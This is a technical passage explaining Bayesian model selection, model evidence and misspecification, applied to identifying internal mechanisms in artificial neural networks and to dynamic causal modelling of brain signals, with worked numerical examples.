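# Bayesian model selection as a way to identify a neural network's internal mechanism, and how misspecification defeats it

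## Mechanisms, candidate sets and model evidence

Bayesian model selection is a statistical method for choosing among rival explanations of the same data. An analyst writes down a few explanations, calculates how probable the data are under each, and prefers the one that gives the highest probability. Neuroscientists use it to compare hypotheses about how brain regions influence one another, most often through dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which fits differential equations for interacting regions to brain recordings. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar choice when several accounts of a network's inner workings fit its behaviour, but they usually choose without calculating these probabilities.

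Both groups want to find a mechanism, meaning the operations a system performs to turn inputs into outputs and the parts that perform them. The candidate set is the finite list of mechanisms that the analyst writes down and compares. Model selection ranks the mechanisms on that list, but the top-ranked one may not match what goes on inside the system.

### Units, circuits and interventions

An artificial neural network consists of many units, or neurons, each of which computes a number called its activation. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a constant called a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Training changes the weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still vary with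 the input.

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which every position in the text carries a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons transform it within a position. Each of these components adds its output to the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this lets an analyst split the network's computation into the separate contributions of its components, which is why it makes sense to talk about the network's "parts".

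A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections hypothesised to carry out a given behaviour. One well-known example is a pair of attention heads that together pick up a pattern from earlier in the text. Such a hypothesis can be wrong or incomplete.

Analysts can test such a hypothesis by observing or by intervening. The standard tool for observing is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the property. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights, and a simple probe still predicted the sentiment with some accuracy. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, so the probe cannot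 have found a mechanism for judging it.

In an intervention, an analyst sets an internal quantity to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream. Causal inference uses the notation $do(V=v)$ for this. The analyst replaces the rule that normally computes $V$ with the constant $v$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the output changes, $V$ has an effect on it. Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment because an analyst can record every activation and overwrite any of them, which nobody can do with a living brain.

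### A candidate set for clock arithmetic

Modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, gives a small but real candidate set. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. Networks that learn this task tend to place each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that use these points. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles and finds the point on the circle at the total angle, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. The Pizza algorithm adds the two points as vectors from the centre. Their sum points along half the total angle or in exactly the opposite direction, and the line it lies on is enough to determine the answer. This requires an absolute value but no multiplication of inputs, and networks built from simple nonlinear units compute absolute values easily.

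Both algorithms give the right answer to every sum, so we can't tell from a network's correct answers which one it uses. The difference is in how the network transforms the points, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two measures that researchers devised to detect it.

Whether two candidates count as different mechanisms also depends on how finely one describes their operations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Clock and Pizza networks, despite their low-level differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. At that level of description they share one mechanism, so model selection cannot choose between them. An analyst who writes down a candidate set therefore also chooses a level of description, often without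 saying so.

### From candidates to probabilities

Before Bayesian comparison can start, each candidate $M$ has to give probabilities for the data $D$. Most candidates have adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as a success rate or the strength of a connection. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta,M)$ is the probability of the data under the candidate at one particular setting of those parameters. The prior $p(\theta\mid M)$ is a distribution stating which settings are plausible before the data arrive. The model evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, is the probability a candidate gives to the observed data, averaged over its parameters under their prior:

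$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid\theta,M)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta .$$

The averaging is what separates this from ordinary curve fitting, where each candidate competes at its best setting. The ratio of two candidates' evidences is the Bayes factor, and its natural logarithm is measured in nats. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, put the rule for using it in one line: posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. For a set of $K$ candidates, each with its own prior probability $p(M_k)$, the same rule reads

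$$p(M_k\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(D\mid M_j)\,p(M_j)} .$$

The left-hand side is the posterior model probability, the probability that a candidate is true given the data and the assumption that one member of the candidate set is true.

The evidence automatically penalizes flexible candidates. A candidate's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one, so a candidate that can fit almost anything assigns little probability to any particular data set. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, illustrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory has a starting number and a fixed whole-number step, each from −50 to 50. Exactly one of the 101 × 101 possible pairs yields the sequence, so the theory's evidence is about 0.0001. A rival theory generates each number from the last by a cubic formula with fractional coefficients. It can also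 fit the sequence perfectly, but only with a tiny share of the coefficients it allows, so its evidence is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Even with equal priors, which express no preference for simplicity, the simple theory ends up roughly forty million times more probable.

Whether a candidate mechanism counts as flexible depends on how the analyst has written it down. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another, and the same is true of a description of a circuit.

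### Ten prompts and two candidates

Suppose an analyst has a hypothesis about what one component of a language model does and tests it on ten prompts. The component behaves as predicted on eight. Candidate A fixes the success rate at 0.9, meaning that the component does what the analyst hypothesized, with occasional interference from elsewhere. Candidate B allows any success rate between 0 and 1, with all rates equally plausible before the test. Under both candidates, each prompt has the same chance of success, independently of the others.

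A has no free parameter, so its evidence is simply the binomial probability of eight successes, $45\times0.9^{8}\times0.1^{2}\approx0.194$. For B the integral gives

$$\int_0^1 45\,p^{8}(1-p)^{2}\,dp=\tfrac{1}{11}\approx0.091 .$$

Under B, the eleven possible counts, from zero to ten, are equally likely, so each has probability 1/11. The Bayes factor in favour of A is about 2.1, or 0.76 nats, and with equal priors A's posterior probability is about 0.68.

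B has lower evidence than A even though it contains a better fit. At a rate of 0.8, the best setting B allows, the likelihood is 0.302, compared with 0.194 for A. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) gives an exact identity that explains the result: the evidence equals the best-fit likelihood multiplied by an Occam factor, a number no greater than one. B's Occam factor is about 0.30 because B also allows rates such as 0.1 and 0.4, which fit the data poorly. A's is one because it allows no other rates. With a different count, B could have had the higher evidence.

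| Successes out of 10 | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Bayes factor, A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.091 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.091 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.194 | 0.091 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.091 | 0.016 |

A Bayes factor of 2.1 is weak. Kass and Raftery describe values between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention". It is also sensitive to B's prior. If the analyst had ruled out rates below 0.5 and spread B's prior evenly over the upper half of the range, B's evidence would rise to 0.176 and the Bayes factor would drop to 1.1, even though the component and the ten results were the same. A higher evidence also doesn't guarantee better predictions after fitting. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) constructs cases in which the model with the higher evidence does worse on new data.

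### Two ways for a winner to mislead

More prompts would cure the weakness of the evidence. They would not cure two other problems, which are easy to run together.

The first is non-identifiability, which occurs when different mechanisms in the candidate set predict the same data, so that no amount of that kind of data can tell them apart. Suppose a third candidate, C, has the same success rate as A, 0.9, but attributes it to a different set of components. The Bayes factor between A and C is then exactly 1, however many prompts are tested. With equal priors on the three candidates, A and C each have a posterior of about 0.40 after the ten prompts, and B has 0.19. Distinguishing A from C requires a different kind of data, such as the results of disabling A's components while leaving C's intact.

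Even interventions do not always identify a single mechanism. Networks often contain redundant routes, each sufficient for the behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues observe that two circuits, each containing a different route, can then both pass the usual tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two papers, from 2023 and 2024, that proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms for the same network on the same algorithmic task, each apparently valid. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) criticises the habit of writing about "the" circuit for a task, since other prompts or extraction settings can yield different circuits that are equally good.

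Méloux and colleagues recommend a Bayesian treatment partly because the posterior stays spread across tied explanations, which makes the ambiguity visible. This works only if the candidate set includes all the tied explanations. If C is removed, A's posterior goes back to 0.68, with no sign that an equally good rival exists.

Misspecification is a different failure, in which no candidate, at any parameter setting, generates data as the true system does. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) writes this condition as $P_0\notin\{P_\theta:\theta\in\Theta\}$, where $P_0$ is the true distribution of the data and the set contains every distribution the model can produce.

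Suppose the component in the ten-prompt example succeeds on every prompt that contains a one-word name and fails on every prompt that contains a two-word name, and that the analyst always tests the two kinds in a ratio of eight to two. The count is then eight out of ten every time, with no chance involved, and neither A nor B can produce that pattern at any setting. After 100 prompts and 80 successes, A's evidence is about 0.0012 and B's about 0.0099, giving B a posterior of 0.89. After 1,000 prompts, B's posterior is 1 to more than fifteen decimal places. Yet B implies that every prompt has the same chance of success, when the component always succeeds on one kind of prompt and always fails on the other.

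Collecting more data made the analyst more certain of a false description. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the influence of a poor prior on the parameters fades as data accumulate, while the effect of a misspecified model generally does not. How much harm misspecification does depends on the question. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) says the harm can range from non-existent to profound, and B covers most of that range. B correctly estimates the average success rate as 0.8, but it also predicts 0.8 for two-word names, which have a true success rate of zero.

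A setting is M-closed when the true model is among the candidates, though the analyst does not know which one it is, and M-open when the true model is not among them. (*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) adds a third category, M-complete, for cases where the true model is outside the list but the analyst can still specify it; here M-open covers both.) Posterior model probabilities sum to one in either setting. The denominator of Bayes' rule sums over only the listed candidates, so a mechanism missing from the list has a prior of zero, and its posterior stays at zero whatever the data. With enough data, the posterior generally settles on the candidate closest to the truth, even if that candidate is still far from it. The closest candidate is the one with the lowest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates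 another, which is zero when the two are identical.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges a logical tension in assigning prior probabilities to models known to be false. One way to resolve it is to stop interpreting the numbers as probabilities that a model is true. Kass and Raftery show that the logarithm of the Bayes factor equals the difference between the two candidates' cumulative scores for predicting each observation from the earlier ones. On this reading neither candidate has to be true, so the comparison is meaningful in an M-open setting. But it only compares how well the candidates predict the network's behaviour, and a candidate can do that well without sharing any of the network's operations. Clock and Pizza, for example, give the same answers to sums through different operations. MacKay writes that "Bayes does not tell you how to invent models", and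 an analyst of a trained network seldom has grounds for thinking that the right one is already on the list. This leaves open when an analyst can infer the network's internal mechanism from the winning candidate.

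## How dynamic causal modelling compares circuits behind brain signals

Neuroscientists who use DCM routinely infer a mechanism from the candidate model that wins the comparison, although they usually cannot record the neural activity they want to explain. They most often work from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, or electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. Friston, Harrison and Penny (2003), in *Dynamic causal modelling*, set out the method for fMRI and treat the stimuli in an experiment as known inputs to a hidden system. The experimenter therefore intervenes on the brain only through what the subject sees, hears or has to do.

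### The state equation

Each candidate is a network of a few brain regions, rarely more than ten. A single number $x_i$ stands for the neural activity in region $i$, and one equation determines how fast all the activities change:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\Big(A+\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_jB^{(j)}\Big)x+Cu .$$

The vector $u$ holds the $m$ experimental inputs, such as one that is 1 while a word is on the screen and 0 otherwise. The entry $a_{ik}$ of $A$ is the influence of region $k$ on the rate of change in region $i$, measured in hertz, when no input is altering that influence. The matching entry of $B^{(j)}$ is how much input $j$ strengthens or weakens it. $C$ contains the direct effects of the inputs on the regions. The equation is called "bilinear" because its only nonlinear terms are products of inputs and activities.

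A circuit hypothesis in DCM is a pattern of zeros in these matrices. One hypothesis might let sound enter only region 1, and another only region 2. One might allow attention to strengthen the connection from region 1 to region 2, while another fixes the corresponding entry of $B$ at zero. The analyst estimates the strengths of the remaining connections.

The matrices describe effective connectivity, the directed influence of one region on another. *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from structural connectivity, the physical wiring of nerve tracts and synapses. An entry can therefore be nonzero even when no nerve fibre joins the two regions. If region 1 acts on region 2 through a third region that the analyst left out, the best-fitting $A$ will contain a direct connection from 1 to 2.

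The equation is also an approximation. *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling via Student-t Parametric Empirical Bayes* (Arhin and Sanyal, 2026) derives it from an unspecified function $dx/dt=F(x,u)$ by a Taylor expansion around an operating point, a reference level of activity. $A$ is then $\partial F/\partial x$ at that point, $C$ is $\partial F/\partial u$, and $B^{(j)}$ is the mixed second derivative $\partial^2F/\partial x\,\partial u_j$. The approximation is good while activity stays near the operating point. Strictly speaking, DCM is therefore always applied in an M-open setting, and the size of the neglected terms determines how much this matters.

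Current software treats each region's connection to itself separately, as $-\tfrac12\exp(\tilde a_{ii})$ hertz. This is negative for any value of $\tilde a_{ii}$, so every region inhibits itself and activity is less likely to run away. Zeidman and colleagues work through an example in which people judged the meaning of words and pictures. In one subject, the estimated self-inhibition of a region in the left frontal lobe was 0.17 Hz during pictures and 4.40 Hz during words. At those rates, activity takes 4.08 seconds to fall by half after a picture and 0.16 seconds after a word. The region therefore responded much more to the rest of the network during pictures.

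### Regions that gate connections

If attention strengthens a connection, some part of the brain presumably does the strengthening. The bilinear equation attributes the change to the experimental input and leaves its neural source open. *Effective connectivity between superior temporal gyrus and Heschl's gyrus*, a study of people listening to white noise, gives this as the reason for using a nonlinear extension:

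$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\Big(A+\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_jB^{(j)}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_kD^{(k)}\Big)x+Cu .$$

Here $n$ is the number of regions, and $D^{(k)}$ describes how activity in region $k$ changes the connections between other regions. Suppose the connection from region 1 to region 2 has a baseline strength of 0.3 Hz, and the corresponding entry of $D^{(3)}$ is 0.5. The connection stays at 0.3 Hz when region 3 is silent and rises to 0.5 Hz when region 3's activity is 0.4. *Modulation of prefrontal couplings by prior belief-related responses in ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2023) compares several models of this kind. In each model, a prefrontal region whose activity rose with the strength of a person's prior belief alters connections among two other prefrontal regions and the thalamus.

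The nonlinear extension adds only products of two regions' activities, so a real connection that has a threshold or saturates at high activity is still outside the candidate set. The gating and bilinear versions can also be hard to tell apart, because an entry in $D^{(3)}$ and an entry in $B$ have nearly the same effect on the data when an input drives region 3 so steadily that $x_3$ follows $u$. Separating them requires an experiment in which region 3's activity varies while the input stays the same.

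### From neural activity to a recorded signal

fMRI does not measure $x$. It measures a signal that depends on blood oxygen and peaks five or six seconds after a stimulus. *Mechanisms of hemispheric specialization* explains that the causal structure of interest is among neurons, so methods that relate the measured signals directly to one another reach it only indirectly. If the blood vessels in region 1 respond slowly, for instance, its signal can lag behind region 2's even when region 1 is driving region 2.

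DCM therefore adds an observation model. For fMRI this is usually the balloon model, which has four quantities for each region. Neural activity $x$ raises a signal $s$ that widens the blood vessels. Blood inflow $f$ then increases, the volume $v$ of blood in the veins swells, and the amount $q$ of haemoglobin without oxygen changes:

$$\dot s=x-\kappa s-\gamma(f-1),\qquad \dot f=s,$$

$$\tau\dot v=f-v^{1/\alpha},\qquad \tau\dot q=\frac{f\,[1-(1-\rho)^{1/f}]}{\rho}-q\,v^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

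The dots denote rates of change. The constants $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ control how quickly the widening signal dies away, $\tau$ is the time blood takes to pass through, $\alpha$ relates volume to flow, and $\rho$ is the share of oxygen that tissue extracts at rest. The predicted fMRI signal is $V_0[k_1(1-q)+k_2(1-q/v)+k_3(1-v)]$, where $V_0$ is the resting blood volume and the $k$'s depend on the scanner and on physiology. Analysts estimate some of these constants together with the connection strengths. For EEG, the observation model maps neural activity to electrical signals. EEG's finer timing also allows a much more detailed neural model, which can represent the cell populations in a column of cortex.

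Solving both sets of equations gives a predicted time series $h(u,\theta)$. The recorded data, written $y$ here, are then

$$y=h(u,\theta)+X\beta+\varepsilon ,$$

where $X\beta$ absorbs slow drifts and the average level of the signal, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise whose variance the analyst also estimates. Zeidman and colleagues report that the default prior expects a noise variance of only 0.0025, on the view that selecting and averaging the data has left mostly signal. In their own example the fitted models explained about 17% of the variance on average. They attribute this to the control trials and rest periods that they had not modelled. An analyst can rank candidates by evidence at that level of fit just as easily as at 90%.

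Each connection that a candidate allows has a Gaussian prior centred on or near zero, while each connection it excludes has a prior so narrow that its strength stays at zero whatever the data. The default priors have changed over time. *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* (Penny, 2012) used a version with a prior mean of about 0.72 seconds for the half-life of a region's activity. The more recent default of −0.5 Hz corresponds to a half-life of 1.4 seconds. Such changes can shift Bayes factors, just as narrowing candidate B's prior did in the ten-prompt example.

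### Free energy in place of the log evidence

The evidence for a DCM is an integral over dozens of parameters, and it has no exact formula. The standard algorithm, variational Laplace, approximates the posterior distribution of the parameters by a Gaussian $q(\theta)$ centred on its peak. It then uses this identity:

$$\ln p(y\mid M)=F+\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid y,M)\big].$$

$F$ is the free energy. The KL divergence is never negative, so $F$ is at most the log evidence, and the two are equal when $q$ is the true posterior. Adjusting $q$ to maximize $F$ therefore improves the approximation to the posterior and gives a substitute for the log evidence.

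The free energy equals accuracy minus complexity. Accuracy is the log probability of the data under the fitted parameters. Complexity measures how far the parameters had to move from their priors, and how precisely the data pinned them down. Leaving aside the noise parameters, Penny writes it as

$$\text{complexity}=\tfrac12(\mu-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(\mu-\mu_0)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|},$$

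where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the prior mean and covariance, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their values after fitting.

Suppose a connection has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fitting gives an estimate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first term is 0.32 and the second is $\ln5\approx1.61$, so the connection adds 1.93 nats of complexity. If including it raises accuracy by 8.3 nats, the net gain is about 6.4 nats, a Bayes factor of roughly 600.

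Two simpler scores subtract a fixed penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the number of data points, or 2.9 nats for 350 points, and Akaike's information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1. Free energy has no complexity penalty for a parameter that the data leave at its prior, so an unused connection can remain in a circuit with almost no penalty. In Penny's simulations, free energy still selected models better than AIC or BIC. Penny notes that extra parameters that duplicate the effect of others may barely lower the free energy, and recommends choosing the simpler model when the difference is small.

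Replacing the log evidence by $F$ also introduces an error that can differ between candidates. From the identity above,

$$F_1-F_2=\ln\frac{p(y\mid M_1)}{p(y\mid M_2)}-(\mathrm{KL}_1-\mathrm{KL}_2).$$

If the Gaussian approximation puts $F$ 1 nat below the log evidence for model 1 and 5 nats below it for model 2, model 1 gains an advantage of 4 nats that has nothing to do with the data. DCM users conventionally treat a difference of 3 nats, a Bayes factor of about 20, as strong evidence. Penny adds that the software computes $F$ with a further approximation, so $F$ is no longer guaranteed to lie below the log evidence. In *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity*, Fales, Song and Lazar (2026) point out that the algorithm can also stop at a local maximum, but they cite earlier work in which variational Laplace and slower sampling methods agreed on which model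 to select.

### From one subject to a group

Most studies record from many people, so the analyst has to combine the evidence across them. Suppose that in a study of eleven people, the log evidence favours model 1 over model 2 by 3 nats for ten of them, but favours model 2 by 40 nats for the eleventh.

A fixed-effects analysis assumes that the same model holds for everyone, so it multiplies the evidences across people. The log Bayes factors therefore add, giving $10\times3-40=-10$. The group Bayes factor is about 22,000 to 1 in favour of model 2, although the data from ten of the eleven people favour model 1.

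Stephan, Penny and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian model selection for group studies*, proposed a random-effects analysis in which different people can have different models. The unknown is now the frequency $r_k$ of each model in the population. The analyst gives these frequencies a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a set of counts $\alpha_k$, one for each model. The algorithm begins as if it had seen each model once, as *Bayesian model selection maps for group studies* describes, and then alternates between two updates:

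$$g_{nk}\propto\exp\big[\ln p(y_n\mid M_k)+\psi(\alpha_k)\big],\qquad \alpha_k=1+\sum_n g_{nk}.$$

Here $g_{nk}$ is the probability that model $k$ generated person $n$'s data, scaled so that each person's probabilities sum to one. The digamma function $\psi$ behaves much like a logarithm, so a model that is common in the group starts with more weight for each person.

In the example, the counts settle at 10.9 for model 1 and 2.1 for model 2, so the expected frequency of model 1 is $10.9/13$, or 0.84. The eleventh person can add at most one to the count for model 2, whether the difference in log evidence is 40 nats or 4,000.

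Researchers usually also report an exceedance probability, which is the probability that a model is more common in the population than any other model in the set. For model 1 it is above 0.99. This does not mean that 99% of people have model 1. In a large enough sample, a model with a frequency of 55% can have an exceedance probability close to one.

A later correction allows for the possibility that the models are equally common and that the apparent difference is due to chance. *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, a study of how people combine their senses, gives the formula for this protected exceedance probability:

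$$\tilde\varphi_k=(1-\mathrm{BOR})\,\varphi_k+\frac{\mathrm{BOR}}{K}.$$

Here $\varphi_k$ is the ordinary exceedance probability, $K$ is the number of models, and BOR, the Bayesian omnibus risk, is the posterior probability that all the models are equally common. In the example, BOR is about 0.09, which lowers the exceedance probability for model 1 to about 0.95.

The fixed-effects answer can be right. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, defend the approach for basic physiology that is unlikely to vary between people, such as the roles of forward and backward connections in vision. If everyone does share one mechanism, and it is in the candidate set, the eleventh recording belongs in the sum at full weight. Misspecification undermines that argument, because a head movement that neither model describes could also produce a gap of 40 nats,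 and the two cases can't be told apart from the total. A random-effects analysis limits the influence of such a recording, but it still counts the person as a user of model 2.

### Families of models

A weakness of random-effects selection is that adding a candidate model can change how the others rank. Penny and colleagues give an example with seventeen people. Seven have data that favour model 1 and ten have data that favour model 2, so model 2 ranks first. The analyst then adds model 3, which is closely related to model 2, and four of the ten now have data that favour model 3 instead. The counts become seven, six and four, so model 1 ranks first even though the data are the same. A fixed-effects analysis avoids this reversal because an extra candidate lowers the probabilities of the others without changing their order.

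Their remedy is to group the candidate models into families that share a feature, such as the region where sound enters, and compare the families. The analyst gives each family the same prior probability, divides it equally among the members, and adds up the members' posterior probabilities to get the family's. With two families of four and twelve models, each model in the smaller family has a prior of 1/8 and each model in the larger has 1/24, so the larger family has no prior advantage. In the seventeen-person example, models 2 and 3 would form one family, accounting for ten of the people.

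Penny and colleagues apply this to fMRI recordings of people listening to speech. They model three brain regions, two in the left temporal lobe (one towards the back and one further forward) and one in the left frontal lobe. Sound could enter through one or more of these regions, which gives seven possibilities. Intelligible speech could alter any number of the six connections between them, including none, which gives 64. Combining each of the seven with each of the 64 gives 448 models.

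| Where sound enters | Log posterior probability, fixed effects | Expected frequency, random effects | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back temporal region only | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Front temporal region only | −25.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Frontal region only | −55.08 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Each combination of two or three | −61.70 to −134.67 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A fixed-effects analysis makes the first family practically certain. A random-effects analysis also ranks it first, but with an expected frequency below one half. The results differ only because the fixed-effects analysis assumes that everyone has the same circuit.

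Sixteen models in the winning family had broadly similar probabilities, so the researchers averaged the connection strengths across them, weighting each model by its posterior probability. In the averages, intelligible speech strengthened only the two connections from the back temporal region to the other regions. The method of approximating the evidence also affected which models ranked highest. With free energy, the ten best models had an average of 4.5 connections that speech could alter, compared with 2.4 in an earlier analysis of the same study that used AIC and BIC.

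The same researchers write that the comparison "has nothing to say about 'true' models" and only identifies the most useful candidate. Stephan and colleagues describe the method more ambitiously, as a way to find the most likely hypothesis about the mechanisms that generated the data. That description assumes an M-closed setting.

### What a DCM result takes for granted

Arhin and Sanyal state that inferences from DCM depend on the chosen regions, the inputs, the allowed connections and the model of blood flow. Any of these choices can be wrong without the comparison revealing it.

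Analysts usually choose regions that responded to the task in an earlier analysis. If the model omits a region that drives two others, those two can appear to be connected. In fMRI, analysts also can't use model evidence to decide which regions to include, because a Bayes factor compares probabilities of the same data, and adding a region adds its time series to the data.

The form of the dynamics is a separate assumption. The standard model represents each region's activity with one number and assumes that the experimental inputs drive all the activity, so it must treat any spontaneous fluctuation as noise. A two-state variant gives each region an excitatory and an inhibitory population, and a stochastic variant estimates the fluctuations, but both are harder to fit. The noise term also assumes Gaussian errors, but a few seconds of head movement produce errors that are not Gaussian.

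DCM's results also depend on the set of candidate circuits. Fales and colleagues call DCM inherently confirmatory because the analyst fixes many connections at zero in advance. Family comparison makes the result less sensitive to near-duplicate candidates, but it cannot add a circuit missing from the set. Researchers dispute DCM's validity partly because of such assumptions.

### How the procedure has changed

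The speech study fitted all 448 models to every subject. Many analysts now fit one full model per subject, with every connection of interest included, and use Bayesian model reduction to calculate the evidence for simpler versions. Friston, Litvak and colleagues describe the technique in *Bayesian model reduction and empirical Bayes for group (DCM) studies*. The Bayes factor for removing a single connection, with the other priors unchanged, is the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density at zero. With the earlier figures, a prior of $0\pm1$ and a posterior of $0.8\pm0.2$, the ratio is $5e^{-8}\approx0.0017$. Removing the connection therefore lowers the log evidence by 6.4 nats, which matches the earlier answer without requiring a second fit.

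At the group level, the same researchers use parametric empirical Bayes, which assumes that everyone has the same connections, with strengths that vary around a group average. It takes a few seconds to run, so it can practically search a very large set of candidates. But every candidate is a pruned version of one full model, so an error in that model's regions, dynamics or observation model is present in all of them.

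Researchers still select among whole models across a group. The current routine in SPM, the standard software for DCM, reports expected frequencies, exceedance probabilities, their protected versions and the omnibus risk. *dynConfiR*, a 2026 package for models of how confident people are in their decisions, applies the same random-effects method to scores based on BIC by default.

Arhin and Sanyal (2026) handle outliers at the level of individual connections. Standard empirical Bayes assumes Gaussian variation between people, so one atypical estimate can shift the group average substantially. They replace the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails give such an estimate less weight without discarding the person. They also calculate the probability that each effect is nonzero. In their simulations, the heavier tails provided most of the protection against contaminated data.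 They then applied the method to recordings of people considering gambles. When they accounted for which version of the task people had done, the estimated group averages remained stable, but the probabilities that effects were nonzero changed more. This suggests that conclusions about which connections exist are more fragile than estimates of their strength.

Fales and colleagues replace the balloon model with a fixed response curve and fit the model by drawing samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, instead of using the Gaussian approximation. The simplification gives the state equation an exact solution within each block of constant stimulation. This cut the computing time for a small model from 35 minutes to under two, but a six-region model still took more than four hours.

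They also used the exact solution to prove conditions under which the connection strengths are identifiable, meaning that two different settings can't produce the same noiseless data. With $d$ regions and $m$ inputs, $m+1$ blocks with suitably varied combinations of stimuli are enough, provided there are at least $d+1$ further observations after the start of each block and some technical conditions hold. One of these conditions requires the connection matrix in each block to have distinct real eigenvalues, which excludes circuits that oscillate. For nine regions and three inputs, about 40 observations are enough. Since a DCM candidate specifies which connections are zero, the result means that two circuits inside the same full model predict different data unless their strengths coincide. This assumes that the full model has the right form.

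They tested what happens when the observation model is wrong by simulating a two-region circuit with known connection strengths and checking how often 95% intervals contained the true values. SPM's intervals did so about 70% of the time when the data came from its own balloon model, but 49% of the time when the data came from a simpler response curve. The new method, which assumes the simpler curve, fell from 96% to 75% when the data came from the balloon model. The two kinds of simulated data also differed in noise level, so the wrong observation model may not explain all of the drop. SPM's predicted signal was almost as close to the true one under the wrong model as under the right one, with mean squared errors of 0.0021 and 0.0019, so an analyst checking the fit would have had little reason to suspect that about half of the intervals missed the true values.

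## Turning a circuit hypothesis about a neural network into a comparable model

A DCM candidate has a model evidence because its noise term gives every possible recording a probability. A circuit hypothesis about an artificial network usually has no such term. For example, an analyst might propose that three attention heads pick the name that completes a sentence. This predicts what the network will do, but not how probable any departure from the prediction would be. Interpretability researchers therefore score a candidate by how often, or how closely, it agrees with the network.

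Analysts arrive at candidate explanations in two ways, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. In where-then-what, the analyst finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts compute. In what-then-where, the analyst writes down an algorithm and then searches the activations for places that could hold its variables. Each approach has its own score. Méloux and colleagues add that nobody has a systematic method for deciding which algorithms to write down.

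### Circuit error and faithfulness

Let $g(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$, and $S(x)$ the output of the circuit when it runs alone. Over a set $X$ of inputs, the circuit error is

$$1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf 1[S(x)=g(x)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. A circuit that agrees with the network on 190 of 200 prompts has an error of 0.05. A finer version uses the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities.

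Deleting everything outside the circuit can put a network into states it never normally enters. For language models, researchers often keep the other components but give them the activations they would have had on a different, "counterfactual" prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use this approach. One of their tasks is indirect object identification, in which a sentence mentions Mary and John, John hands something over, and the network has to name Mary as the recipient. They score a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

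$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the network prefers one answer to another, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, which is the network with every component replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full network, 0 for the empty circuit and 3.8 for the candidate, the faithfulness is 0.95.

A search method could do well on this score just by returning large circuits. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and take the area under the resulting curve. This area averages over the circuits that one search method finds at different sizes, so it ranks search methods but doesn't establish which circuit to believe. It only slightly resembles the averaging in model evidence.

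### One interchange intervention, step by step

The what-then-where approach relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change inside the network always lead to the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the two outputs match.

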